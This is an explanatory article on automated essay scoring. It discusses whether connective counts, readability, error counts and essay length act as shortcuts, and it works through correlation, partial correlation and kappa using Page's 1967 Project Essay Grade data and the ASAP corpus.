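# Conjunctions, transition phrases, readability and error counts as shortcuts in automated essay scoring

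## How essays are scored and what makes a text feature a shortcut

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to predict the score a human rater would give an essay. The field began in 1966, when Ellis Page showed that a program could come fairly close to human scores by counting properties of the text. Testing companies have since scored millions of essays by machine. Much of the debate about the practice is over why machine and human scores agree. A program can easily count an essay's conjunctions, transition phrases (e.g. "however" or "for example") and errors, and measure the word and sentence lengths used in a readability index, a formula that estimates how hard a text is to read. These measures often correlate with human scores, but a program can compute them without understanding the essay's argument.

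### Raters, rubrics and three kinds of scoring system

Raters in large examinations work from a rubric, a written description of what each score level requires. Many give a holistic score, a single number for the essay's overall quality. In *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020) trace the criteria in these rubrics to studies such as one from 1961, in which 53 academics, lawyers, editors and business executives sorted 300 student essays by merit without being given a definition of merit. The readers fell into five groups, which gave the most weight to ideas, form, flavour (style and originality), mechanics and wording respectively. The essay rubric for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, still covers most of these concerns. A top essay takes a clear and insightful position, supports it with compelling reasons or examples, connects its ideas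 logically, and shows good vocabulary and command of written English.

Raters learn to apply a rubric from examples. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), which covers the state's school tests, describes meetings where educators pick "anchor responses" that are clear examples of each score point. Raters study the annotated anchors, score practice sets, and must pass a qualification set before they score any student's work.

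An automated scoring engine is trained to predict the score that human scorers would give. Texas trains its engine on field-test answers that humans have scored, then tests it on answers it has not processed. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, but this requirement does not cover how it arrives at a score.

Automated systems score essays in roughly three ways. One is a feature-based model, which combines counted features using weights fitted to human scores. A well-known example is e-rater, from the American testing company ETS. The features stand in for phrases in the rubric, sometimes only loosely. For example, *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) lists the features behind the writing scores in ETS's test of English for non-native speakers, and the number of sentences is one of the measures used to represent well-elaborated explanations.

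A neural scorer is a neural network that learns its own features from human-scored essays. In *Automated Essay Scoring*, Ke and Ng date the first one for holistic scores to 2016. It took the words of an essay as input and produced a score, so nobody had to choose which features to count.

An LLM grader is a general large language model instructed to score essays. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, gave two such models the essay question, the essay, the rubric and the permitted score range, and asked for a score with an explanation. This approach needs no scored essays for training. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe a hybrid scorer in which language models extract features from an answer and a regression fitted to human ratings turns them into a score.

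Testing programs use automated scoring in 2026. In the version of the TOEFL iBT that starts on 21 January 2026, an AI engine trained on human ratings scores the writing tasks under human oversight, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). In the Texas procedure, an automated engine scores every English-language written answer first, and human scorers then see at least a quarter of them.

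### Correlation, variance explained, partial correlation and kappa

A correlation coefficient (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all essays, of the essay's difference from the average on one quantity times its difference from the average on the other. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Suppose five essays contain 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 connectives (conjunctions and transition phrases) and receive scores of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The products add up to 16, and the squared differences add up to 40 for the connectives and 10 for the scores, so r = 16 / √(40 × 10) = 0.8.

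The square of r is the variance explained, the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line prediction from the feature accounts for. It is 64% in the example, 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 9% for a correlation of 0.3. On the scale that Kundu and Barbosa use, correlations from 0.4 to 0.59 count as "moderate", but even a correlation of 0.59 leaves 65% of the variance unexplained.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), six components of the linguistic surface and the institution that set the work together explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged marks of several language models and 11.1% in human marks. Part of that gap arises because averaging cancels the individual models' random errors and leaves the tendencies they share.

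A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after one removes the part of each that a third predicts. Let *a* be the correlation between a feature and the score, *b* the correlation between the feature and essay length, and *c* the correlation between the score and essay length. Then

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

With a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.7, the numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is 0.57, so the partial correlation is 0.14. A feature that seemed to explain 25% of the variance explains only about 2% of the variance that length leaves unexplained. If the feature had depended only weakly on length, with b = 0.2, the partial correlation would have been 0.51.

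Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena observe in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* that researchers mostly report agreement between two sets of scores as quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 minus the average squared difference between the paired scores divided by the average squared difference expected if the same scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a rater gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives them 1, 2, 4 and 3. The average squared difference is 0.5, random pairing would give 2.5, and kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. If the machine had given 4, 2, 3 and 1, it would still have matched the rater exactly on two essays, but kappa would be −0.8, because squaring gives large disagreements more weight.

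Kappa also reflects differences in severity between the rater and the machine, which correlation does not measure. If the rater gives four essays 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, but kappa is 0.38. Albatarni and Elsayed show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that kappa can be unstable or misleading, depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the score range.

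Whatever statistic is used, machine-human agreement depends partly on whether the human score comes from one rater or an average of several. For TOEFL writing, Manna reports a correlation of 0.86 between machine and human scores and 0.85 between two human raters. However, the machine was compared with the average of two raters, which contains less random error than either rater's score alone, so the comparison somewhat overstates the machine's performance relative to a single human rater.

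### The ASAP corpus

Many studies in this field use the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) corpus, released for a public competition in 2012. It holds about 13,000 essays by US pupils in grades 7 to 10, each scored by two or three raters. The essays answer eight questions, of which two call for an argument, two for a narrative, and four for a response to a text the pupils have read. Kundu and Barbosa list between 723 and 1,805 essays per question, while Ke and Ng give a larger total of 17,450.

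The raters agree only partly. On the first question, which asks for an opinion on the usefulness of computers, Kundu and Barbosa found a correlation of 0.72 between the two raters' scores, so one rater's scores explain 52% of the variance in the other's.

The corpus has defects that especially affect counted features. Ke and Ng point out that the published texts have lost their paragraph breaks, and that the organisers removed names and most other capitalised words, so a count of capitalisation errors may not reflect what the pupil wrote. The score range also differs between questions, from 0–3 up to 0–60, which makes it awkward to train one model on all eight. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025) present a successor, ASAP 2.0, in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*. It contains about 25,000 argumentative essays that respond to source texts, uses consistent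 rubrics, and includes the source texts and demographic data that the original lacks.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose the number of transition phrases in a set of essays correlates 0.5 with the score. Raters may be rewarding the phrases, and under the GRE rubric they have some reason to, since a well-placed "therefore" helps connect ideas logically.

Another possibility is that raters ignore the phrases, and that able writers happen to use more of them alongside the clear reasoning that earns the score.

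The count may instead grow with essay length. A 500-word essay has room for more of almost any word than a 200-word essay, and longer essays tend to score higher. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word count in ASAP 2.0.

Any of these explanations can produce the same correlation of 0.5 between phrase count and score. If raters reward the phrases and nothing else connects phrase count to score, 0.5 is the strength of that reward. If ability is the only link and correlates 0.71 with each, then phrase count and score correlate 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The same calculation applies if the only link is length. A researcher who has only the phrase counts and the scores could see the same scatter plot in all three cases.

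A partial correlation that controls for length reduces the 0.5 to zero if length is the only link between phrase count and score, and does not shrink it if phrase count is unrelated to length. But it does not separate a reward for the phrases from the effect of the writer's ability, because researchers seldom have a measure of ability apart from the essay. Kundu and Barbosa argue that good essays are longer because better students get more done in the time allowed, and that length itself has no real bearing on the score. Their data do not test this, but if they are right, controlling for length also removes some of the effect of ability.

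An experiment can help test whether transition phrases themselves raise essay scores or only correlate with higher ones. Researchers can add ten transition phrases to an essay, change nothing else, and have raters score both versions without knowing which is which. The altered version should score higher if raters reward the phrases themselves, but about the same if ability or length explains the correlation.

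Any model fitted to such essays has the same ambiguity. A regression with the phrase count as its only feature gives it the same weight in all three cases. Adding word count as a second feature removes the phrase count's weight if length was the common cause. If ability was the common cause, the weight stays, and a student who pads an essay with "moreover" and "in addition" gets points from the model that no rater would have given.

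### Proxy, shortcut and construct-irrelevant feature

A proxy is a measurable feature used in place of a quality that nobody can measure directly. The idea dates from the start of the field, when Page distinguished an essay's true characteristics ("trins") from the approximations available to a computer ("proxes"), and was content to work with the proxes. Some rubric criteria do not need a proxy. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani note that a program can detect misspellings and specific grammatical errors reasonably directly. For organisation or coherence, people can annotate a large number of essays for that one quality, and a model can then learn which measurable properties go with their judgments. It is unclear how to write annotation instructions for precise word choice, so developers may fall back on word frequency, reasoning that a writer who knows rarer words is more likely to pick the exact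 one.

A proxy becomes a shortcut when a scoring system relies on it and it stops being correlated with quality. The problem may not be visible in the training essays, where the proxy and quality are mostly correlated. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require inspecting the model's internals. A shortcut is present when the machine's scores correlate much more strongly with the proxy than human scores do. The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their spacing. In the paper's recordings of English learners, examiners' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of words spoken, so an automated marker with a correlation well above 0.66 would fail. The test also covers negative proxies, which are features associated with lower scores.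 The paper's example in speech is hesitations, and the obvious one in essays would be the error count.

The test is useful but can mislead in both directions. Machine scores often contain less random error than a single rater's, which by itself raises their correlation with any feature that matters to both. A marker could also match the examiners' correlation of 0.66 exactly and still give a high mark to someone who talks at length and says nothing. Gao and colleagues address this second problem with a stricter setting of their training method, which further lowers reliance on the proxy but reduces accuracy somewhat. Only responses in which the cue and the quality diverge, by accident or by design, can show directly which one a marker follows.

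A construct-irrelevant feature is a property of the answer that is unrelated to the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether a feature qualifies depends on the test. Walsh and Ivan used a situational judgment test, in which students write what they would do in a difficult situation at work or in a group project. Spelling is irrelevant there because the test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration. In a writing test, spelling is part of what raters should score, but it can still be a shortcut if a model uses the number of misspellings to predict how well the essay is argued.

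Connectives are harder to judge than spelling because the same word can be evidence of good reasoning or of its absence. In "Roger broke his tooth. However, he did not go to the dentist," the word "however" is correct, because a reader would expect Roger to go. *Roger Broke His Tooth. However, He Went to the Dentist*, the title of a study of how readers judge connectives (Zufferey and Gygax, 2020), misuses the word. Roger does what a reader would expect, so the connective should be "so". A program that counts transition phrases adds one in either case. Both versions are grammatical and correctly spelled, so an ordinary error count doesn't distinguish them, and their readability scores are nearly the same. Telling them apart requires knowing that people usually go to the dentist when they break a tooth.

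Such mistakes are common in the essays that these systems score. *Mastering Connectives in a Second Language* quotes the language teacher Crewe, who in 1990 called the misuse of logical connectives "an almost universal feature" of writing by students of English as a second language. Crewe gave the example of Hong Kong students who wrote "on the contrary" when they meant "however". Human readers do not reliably catch these mistakes either, and Zufferey and Gygax set out to explain why some readers struggle to evaluate both incorrect and correct uses. If raters overlook a misused "however", the scores used to train the machine will not reflect the error.

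## Project Essay Grade: thirty counted features in 1966 and 1967

The first essay-scoring program counted connectives. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, had taught high-school English and remembered long weekends of marking. In *Project Essay Grade*, Page (2003) recalls writing his first scoring strategies in the programming language FORTRAN after a 1964 meeting at Harvard on the computer analysis of English. The College Board, which was grading hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand, provided the first funding. Pupils wrote by hand, so somebody had to transfer every essay to tape or punched cards before the computer could process it.

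Criticism of the project began before Page had published his first results. In *Look Upon Ayodha*, a research memorandum for ETS, Davis (1965) discussed three papers on the project from a psychologists' symposium that year.

### Trins and proxes

Page used "trins" to mean the intrinsic qualities of an essay, such as good diction, and "proxes" to mean the approximations that a computer could measure in their place. One prox for diction was the share of an essay's words on the Dale list, a published list of familiar English words.

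Using this prox assumes that writers with good diction use fewer common words and that raters reward good diction. A correlation between common words and scores doesn't test either assumption separately. It could also arise if raters are impressed by rare words, whether or not the words fit.

Page settled for proxes because, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount, he thought nobody understood the psychology of judging essays well enough to program it. People would readily explain their judgments, but "the fuzziness and inutility of their thinking" showed as soon as someone tried to code the explanation. He therefore defined an essay's true quality as the average rating that many competent judges would give it, and had the computer predict that average. Under this definition, any bias the judges share becomes part of the quality to be predicted. Chung and Baker, writing in the same book as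 Page's 2003 chapter, note that there had been little work on how far such models pick up the biases of human raters.

### The features and their weights

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) analysed 272 school essays, each judged independently by at least four teachers. A computer program measured thirty features of each essay. Many were punctuation counts, including commas, dashes and apostrophes, and one recorded whether the essay had a title.

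Page then fitted a multiple regression, which finds the set of weights that best predicts the teachers' average rating from all thirty features at once:

predicted rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

Each x is an essay's value on one feature, in standard deviations above or below the mean, and the rating is also in standard deviations from its mean. A weight of 0.32 for essay length means an essay one standard deviation longer than another gets a predicted rating 0.32 standard deviations higher, if the two are equal on the other 29 features. The table gives eight of the thirty features, with the square of the correlation in the last column.

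| Feature | Correlation with teachers' rating | Regression weight | Variance explained by the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of word length (standard deviation) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 28% |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 | 26% |
| Common words on the Dale list | −0.48 | −0.07 | 23% |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 | 4% |
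| Connective words | 0.18 | −0.02 | 3% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | −0.12 | 0.06 | 1% |

The three strongest correlations are all for measures of vocabulary. Connectives and spelling errors, which a teacher might mention when explaining a mark, have much weaker correlations.

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100%, yet all thirty features together explained only about half of the variance in the ratings, so the features must overlap heavily. For instance, an essay with long words will usually have few words on the Dale list, so the two measures largely repeat the same information.

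### Why connectives got almost no weight

Essays with more connectives got somewhat higher ratings, but in the regression the weight for connectives is slightly below zero. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two features. Let *a* be the correlation between connectives and the rating, *b* the correlation between connectives and a second feature, and *c* the correlation between that second feature and the rating. Then

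weight for connectives = (a − b × c) / (1 − b²)

The numerator is the same as in a partial correlation, and *a* is 0.18. If the second feature is the spread of word length, *c* is 0.53, and the weight falls to zero once *b* reaches 0.34. That much overlap is plausible because connectives such as "nevertheless" and "consequently" are long words. If the second feature is essay length, *c* is 0.32, and *b* would have to reach 0.56 for the weight to fall to zero. Connectives also tend to come with commas, and in the full model 29 other features can each account for part of the original 0.18, so no single overlap has to be large.

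The weight of −0.02 means that among essays alike on the other 29 features, those with more connectives did not get higher ratings. The teachers may still have rewarded apt connectives and marked down misused ones, since the two effects would largely cancel when both kinds are counted together.

Essays with more subordinating conjunctions (e.g. "because" or "although") got slightly lower ratings, but the feature's weight in the model is positive. A reader who saw only the weights would therefore get the direction of the relationship wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that these essays tended to have plainer vocabulary, which the model already accounts for through other features.

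Weights are also a poor guide to importance. Spelling errors have a larger weight than common words, 0.13 against 0.07, but common words alone explain about five times as much of the variance as spelling errors alone. The weight for common words is small because the two word-length measures carry much of the same information.

When two features are nearly interchangeable, small chance differences in the sample can determine how the regression divides the weight between them. Average word length correlates 0.51 with the ratings, and the spread of word length correlates 0.53. If the two measures correlated 0.9 with each other and were the only features in the model, average word length would get a weight of 0.17 and the spread 0.37. If the two correlations with the ratings were reversed in a new batch of essays, the weights would be reversed too, but the predictions would be about as accurate.

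Multiplying each feature's correlation by its weight and adding up the products gives the variance explained by the whole model. For Page's thirty features the sum is 0.504, of which essay length contributes 0.10 and the spread of word length 0.16. The individual products aren't each feature's share of the explained variance, because a feature can't explain a negative amount and the products for connectives (−0.004) and subordinating conjunctions (−0.007) are negative.

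### How closely the computer matched the teachers

The correlation between the model's predictions and the teachers' average ratings was 0.71, so the features explained about 50% of the variance. This figure is somewhat inflated because Page fitted the thirty weights to these same 272 essays, so some of the fit is due to chance. A standard adjustment for the number of features lowers the correlation to about 0.67. For Page's 1966 analysis, which used 276 essays and 32 features, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani give an adjusted correlation of 0.65.

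A better check is cross-validation, in which researchers fit the weights on some essays and test them on others. Page did this with 138 essays, published the correlations among five "judges", labelled A to E, and asked which one was the computer. Page identified it as judge C in a 2003 chapter. Its scores correlated 0.51, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.49 with those of the four teachers, an average of 0.50. The teachers' correlations with one another ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 and averaged 0.55. Page likened the result to passing the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers.

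The teachers set a low standard, though. At a correlation of 0.55, one teacher's ratings explain only 30% of the variance in another's. The disagreement also limits how well any program can appear to do, since no program can predict one teacher's random variation. Statisticians allow for this with a correction for unreliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

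Reliability here is the correlation expected between the ratings and a second set produced in the same way. For a single teacher it is about 0.55. Its square root, 0.74, is the correlation expected between one teacher's ratings and the average of an unlimited number of similar teachers. Even a program that predicted that average perfectly would correlate only 0.74 with a single teacher. Dividing the computer's 0.50 by 0.74 gives an estimated correlation of 0.68 with the average, so the computer was slightly worse than a typical teacher.

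A test in the 1990s, after Page had revived the project, shows the effect of rater error without any correction. His program scored 300 essays from an examination for new teachers. Six judges had rated each essay. The 2003 chapter reports that the program's scores correlated 0.74 on average with those of the individual judges. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) reports a correlation of 0.88 with the average of all six. The program's scores were the same in both comparisons, but averaging the judges' ratings cancelled out much of their random error.

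Page's 1967 paper also applied the correction to 256 essays that teachers had rated on five traits. In the table, the adjusted column adjusts for the number of features, and the last column also adjusts for the unreliability of the ratings.

| Trait | Reliability of the ratings | Multiple correlation | Adjusted | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas or content | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
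| Organisation | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mechanics | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Creativity | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The correction raises every figure, especially where the raters agreed least. The figure for creativity rises by 0.12, and the figure for mechanics by only 0.05. The result seems odd because a program that counted commas and spelling errors predicted creativity better than mechanics.

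This is probably because the raters did not judge each trait separately. Page wrote in 2003 that trait ratings tend to correlate highly with one another because many judges give much the same overall opinion under every heading. A program that predicts this overall opinion will then also appear to predict creativity, so the 0.78 for ideas is weak evidence that the features measured ideas.

The correction removes only random error. If most teachers overrate essays with long words, that preference is part of the ideal average, and a program that also overrates them gets a higher corrected correlation.

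Later accounts also mix corrected and uncorrected figures. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) credits Page's 1966 work with correlations of 0.71 to 0.78. The 0.71 matches the 1967 paper's uncorrected correlation for overall quality, and the 0.78 matches its corrected estimates for ideas and creativity.

### Could students insert the proxies?

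In a 1966 passage that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani quote, Page acknowledged that a shrewd student might insert whichever proxies earn a good grade. According to the weights in his table, increasing both essay length and the spread of word length by one standard deviation, with the other features unchanged, raises the predicted rating by 0.62 standard deviations. Adding connectives would not directly raise the rating, since their weight is −0.02. But it would make the essay longer, and long connectives such as "nevertheless" and "consequently" would add to the word-length measures, so a student who padded an essay with them might still gain.

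Page later answered, in the 2003 chapter, that his models used 30 to 40 variables, too many for anyone to coach a writer on at once. A student who had mastered them all would probably be a good writer. This is a reasonable defence against a student who tries to imitate a good essay in every respect, but the 1967 weights suggest that a student could raise a score a good deal by working on only a few features.

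Educators also worried that teachers would coach students to write long essays. Page and his colleagues' defence was secrecy, and they told Viadero that they did not plan to disclose which indirect variables the program measured. That would make coaching harder, but the educators had already guessed that length was one of the variables.

Nicolas Wright, a student who had by then tried to fool the program, told Viadero that he got a high score for a grammatical but nonsensical essay. It argued that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks, and sharks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. This is a single anecdote, but researchers later tested more systematically whether e-rater could be fooled. Page's group replied that few students would risk failing a real test this way, and that the computer could flag odd essays for a person to review. In 2003 Page acknowledged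 that nobody had shown the program could flag such essays comprehensively. He had also recommended that, for the time being, at least one human judge look at every essay the computer graded.

Critics said the program counted the wrong things. Page replied that testing companies also judge human raters by correlation, dropping those who agree too little with the others, and he saw no reason to hold a computer to a different standard. His comparison does not account for what happens once students know how the scoring works. A teacher who reads the aardvark essay can notice that it is absurd, even if her ratings of ordinary essays correlate no better with her colleagues' ratings than the computer's do.

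Page admitted in 1967 that the programs "largely ignored" the order of words, so they had little chance of detecting a misused conjunction. "Because the road was icy, the car crashed" and "Because the car crashed, the road was icy" contain the same words and the same comma, so all eight features in the first table have identical values for both. The program would count the "because" in the second sentence even though that sentence reverses cause and effect.

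Writing teachers mostly dismissed the project as misguided and trivial, according to Haswell's *Automatons and Automated Scoring*. Haswell credits Arthur Daigon, who had spoken at the 1965 symposium, with the more accurate forecast. Daigon predicted in 1966 that computer essay grading would first find practical use in tests that are not returned to the writers, perhaps large-scale ones. Students taking such tests have a strong incentive to learn what the program counts, and they never see which parts of their essays earned the score.

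## Conjunctions, transition phrases and essay length in school essays

In Page's 1967 sample, connectives correlated 0.18 with the teachers' ratings. In 2024, Kundu and Barbosa found much higher correlations in the ASAP school essays, up to 0.50 for coordinating conjunctions. Essay length also correlated more strongly with scores in their data, at 0.74 compared with 0.32 in Page's. Longer essays have room for more conjunctions, so both increases may have the same cause.

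### What Kundu and Barbosa counted

Kundu and Barbosa used two of the eight ASAP questions. For Task 1, eighth-graders wrote 1,783 argumentative letters to a local newspaper about the effects of computers on people. Two raters scored each letter holistically from 1 to 6. For Task 7, seventh-graders wrote 1,569 narratives about patience. Two raters scored each narrative from 0 to 3 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation), and the main analysis uses the total. The rubric doubles the points for ideas, but the averages in the paper suggest that the human totals do not.

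The Task 1 rubric describes an essay at score 3 as having "few transitions", one at score 5 as having transitional language throughout, and one at score 6 as using "sophisticated transitional language". Under the Task 7 rubric, essays should connect ideas or events clearly, but the rubric does not mention transitional language.

Kundu and Barbosa counted the total number of conjunctions in each essay and the number of different ones, and did the same for transition phrases. Their printed list of FANBOYS words (for, and, but, or, yet, so) omits "nor", which probably matters little because pupils seldom use it. The paper does not describe excluding words that are not conjunctions in context, such as the preposition "for" in "for three hours". The transition phrases came from a web page by the writing-software company Grammarly.

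The effect sizes in the paper's appendix imply that the average letter contained about 18 conjunctions but only four different ones. It also had about eight transition phrases, with roughly four different ones. The average narrative had about nine conjunctions and five transition phrases, with about three different ones of each.

### Correlations with human scores

The table gives the correlation of each count with each rater's scores, with the variance explained in brackets.

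| Feature | Task 1, rater 1 | Task 1, rater 2 | Task 7, rater 1 | Task 7, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.74 (55%) | 0.75 (56%) | 0.62 (38%) | 0.63 (40%) |
| Sentences | 0.63 (40%) | 0.65 (42%) | 0.61 (37%) | 0.61 (37%) |
| All conjunctions | 0.50 (25%) | 0.49 (24%) | 0.39 (15%) | 0.40 (16%) |
| Different conjunctions | 0.35 (12%) | 0.35 (12%) | 0.31 (10%) | 0.32 (10%) |
| All transition phrases | 0.34 (12%) | 0.37 (14%) | 0.36 (13%) | 0.37 (14%) |
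| Different transition phrases | 0.35 (12%) | 0.39 (15%) | 0.43 (18%) | 0.45 (20%) |

Word count is the best predictor in every column. According to the paper's abstract, none of the features in general correlates strongly with scores, but a correlation of 0.74 is "strong" on the paper's own scale.

On Task 1, word count correlates 0.74 with rater 1's scores, slightly higher than the 0.72 correlation between the two raters. This is possible because rater 2's scores contain random error and word counts contain almost none. Dividing 0.74 by the square root of 0.72, the correction for unreliability that Page used, gives 0.87. If the two raters' errors are independent, word count would explain about 76% of the variance in the average score of an unlimited number of similar raters.

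A scoring rule that uses only essay length does fairly well across the ASAP corpus. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tests one as a baseline. The rule gives the shortest essay in a batch the lowest score, the longest the highest, and the others scores in between according to length. Its agreement with human scores was 0.523, without being trained on them.

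Connectives predict scores less well. The total number of transition phrases predicts scores about equally well for the letters and the narratives, and the number of different phrases predicts them better for the narratives. If the raters followed the Task 1 rubric and rewarded transitional language, one might expect both counts to predict scores better for the letters. The comparison is rough, because the two tasks also differ in genre, age group and score scale.

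Kundu and Barbosa also analysed trait scores for the Task 1 letters. These came from ASAP++, a later set of annotations with a score from 1 to 6 for each trait.

| Trait | Words | All conjunctions | Different conjunctions | All transition phrases | Different transition phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and content | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Organisation | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
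| Word choice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Conventions | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The total number of conjunctions explains between 16% and 19% of the variance in each trait, and word count explains 40% to 46%. The paper takes the correlations for connectives as a sign that human raters recognise and reward coherence. If that were the main reason for the correlations, connectives should correlate most strongly with organisation. But conjunctions correlate least with organisation, and they correlate about as well with conventions, which covers spelling and punctuation. The differences are small enough to be chance. The trait scores may largely repeat one overall impression, as they probably did for Page's raters.

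### Repetition, variety or length

The total number of conjunctions in an essay predicts its score better than the number of different conjunctions. Kundu and Barbosa infer that pupils who join more clauses and write more complex sentences get higher scores.

Their count can't show this, because conjunctions often join single words or short phrases. The Task 1 question contains the phrase "enjoying nature, and interacting with family and friends", in which neither "and" joins two clauses. When a conjunction joins two main clauses, the result is a compound sentence. Complex sentences use subordinating conjunctions such as "because", which are not on the FANBOYS list.

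A simpler explanation is that the total number of conjunctions keeps growing as an essay gets longer, while the number of different conjunctions soon levels off. A pupil who writes another paragraph will probably use "and" several more times, but the average letter already contains four of the six words on the list, so another paragraph can add at most two. The number of different conjunctions therefore carries less information about length than the total does, so it would predict scores less well even if raters ignored conjunctions.

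One weak letter reprinted in the paper has nine conjunctions in 90 words, mostly "or". That is half the average number per letter but a higher rate per word than average. To test whether joining more clauses earns marks, a researcher would need at least the rate of conjunctions per word, and preferably a count of the joined clauses.

Transition phrases show the opposite pattern, at least in the narratives. The number of different phrases has a correlation of 0.43 with rater 1's scores, compared with 0.36 for the total number of phrases. The gap is similar for rater 2. Kundu and Barbosa suggest that varied transitions may reflect better storytelling.

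This suggestion is more plausible, because length alone would not obviously favour variety over the total. A pupil who links every event with the same phrase raises the total without showing much skill. However, the number of different phrases also rises with length, and a pupil who knows more transition phrases probably has a larger vocabulary, so raters may be responding to the vocabulary. The gap between the two counts is only 0.01 or 0.02 in the letters, so there is little sign that variety matters for argumentative essays.

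### How much of the correlation remains after controlling for length?

For Task 1, the paper reports that rater 1's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the number of conjunctions and 0.74 with word count. It doesn't report the correlation between the number of conjunctions and word count, which is also needed to calculate a partial correlation that controls for length.

Suppose it is 0.7. This is an assumed value, chosen for illustration. Then

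partial correlation = (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.74) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.74²)) = −0.018 / 0.480 ≈ −0.04

With an assumed value of 0.6, the partial correlation would be about 0.10. Conjunctions would then explain about 1% of the variance that length leaves unexplained, compared with 25% of the total variance before adjusting for length. With an assumed value of 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.22, and conjunctions would still be somewhat useful.

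The partial correlation is zero when the missing figure, the feature's correlation with length, equals the feature's correlation with the score divided by the score's correlation with length. The next table gives this value for each feature, using rater 1's scores. A feature whose correlation with length is above this value is negatively related to scores among essays of the same length.

| Feature | Task 1 | Task 7 |
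|---|---|---|
| All conjunctions | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Different conjunctions | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| All transition phrases | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Different transition phrases | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The total number of conjunctions could easily have a correlation of 0.68 with essay length. The number of different transition phrases in the narratives is less likely to have a correlation as high as 0.69, because repeating a phrase does not increase the count. This feature therefore has the best chance of predicting scores independently of length.

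The other scores for the same letters give a partial check. If length were the only link between conjunctions and scores, the ratio of the two correlations should be about the same for every score, because the letters and their conjunctions are the same. The ratio is 0.65 for rater 2 and between 0.63 and 0.67 for the five traits, close to 0.68, as the length explanation predicts. But the ratios would also agree if all the scores reflected one overall impression of the letter, whatever its source.

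Kundu and Barbosa could settle the question for each task by publishing the correlation between each connective count and word count. Other researchers could also calculate it, since the ASAP essays are public.

*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) reports partial correlations for 930 essays from an earlier, computer-based TOEFL. Word count correlated about 0.90 with the holistic score, partly because the researchers deliberately included more very weak and very strong essays than a random sample would contain. One automated feature compared the number of discourse units in an essay, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, with an ideal number. Removing the effect of length reduced this feature's correlation with the holistic score from 0.69 to 0.11, and its correlation with human scores for organisation from 0.70 to 0.23.

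Controlling for length can strengthen a feature's correlation with the score. In the same essays, it raised the correlation between average word length and the holistic score from 0.13 to 0.38. Average word length was almost unrelated to essay length, so controlling for length removed most of the variation in scores but left the part that word length predicted.

Another approach is to study essays of similar length. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2026) compiled 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, most of them 500 to 600 words long. They describe length as a confounding variable (one that can create a misleading correlation between two others) in ASAP and other collections of timed essays, but not in theirs. Any correlation between conjunctions and scores in their collection should therefore have little to do with length.

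The collection would suit a test of connectives, since its rubric included smooth transitions and raters had already scored each essay for cohesion, meaning its use of linking words and phrases. But a lower correlation than in ASAP would not prove that length explains the ASAP figure, because the collections also differ in other ways. The writers of the longer essays were older and were not native speakers. About 90% of their essays scored between 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, which leaves less variation for any feature to predict.

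### Is length merit or bias?

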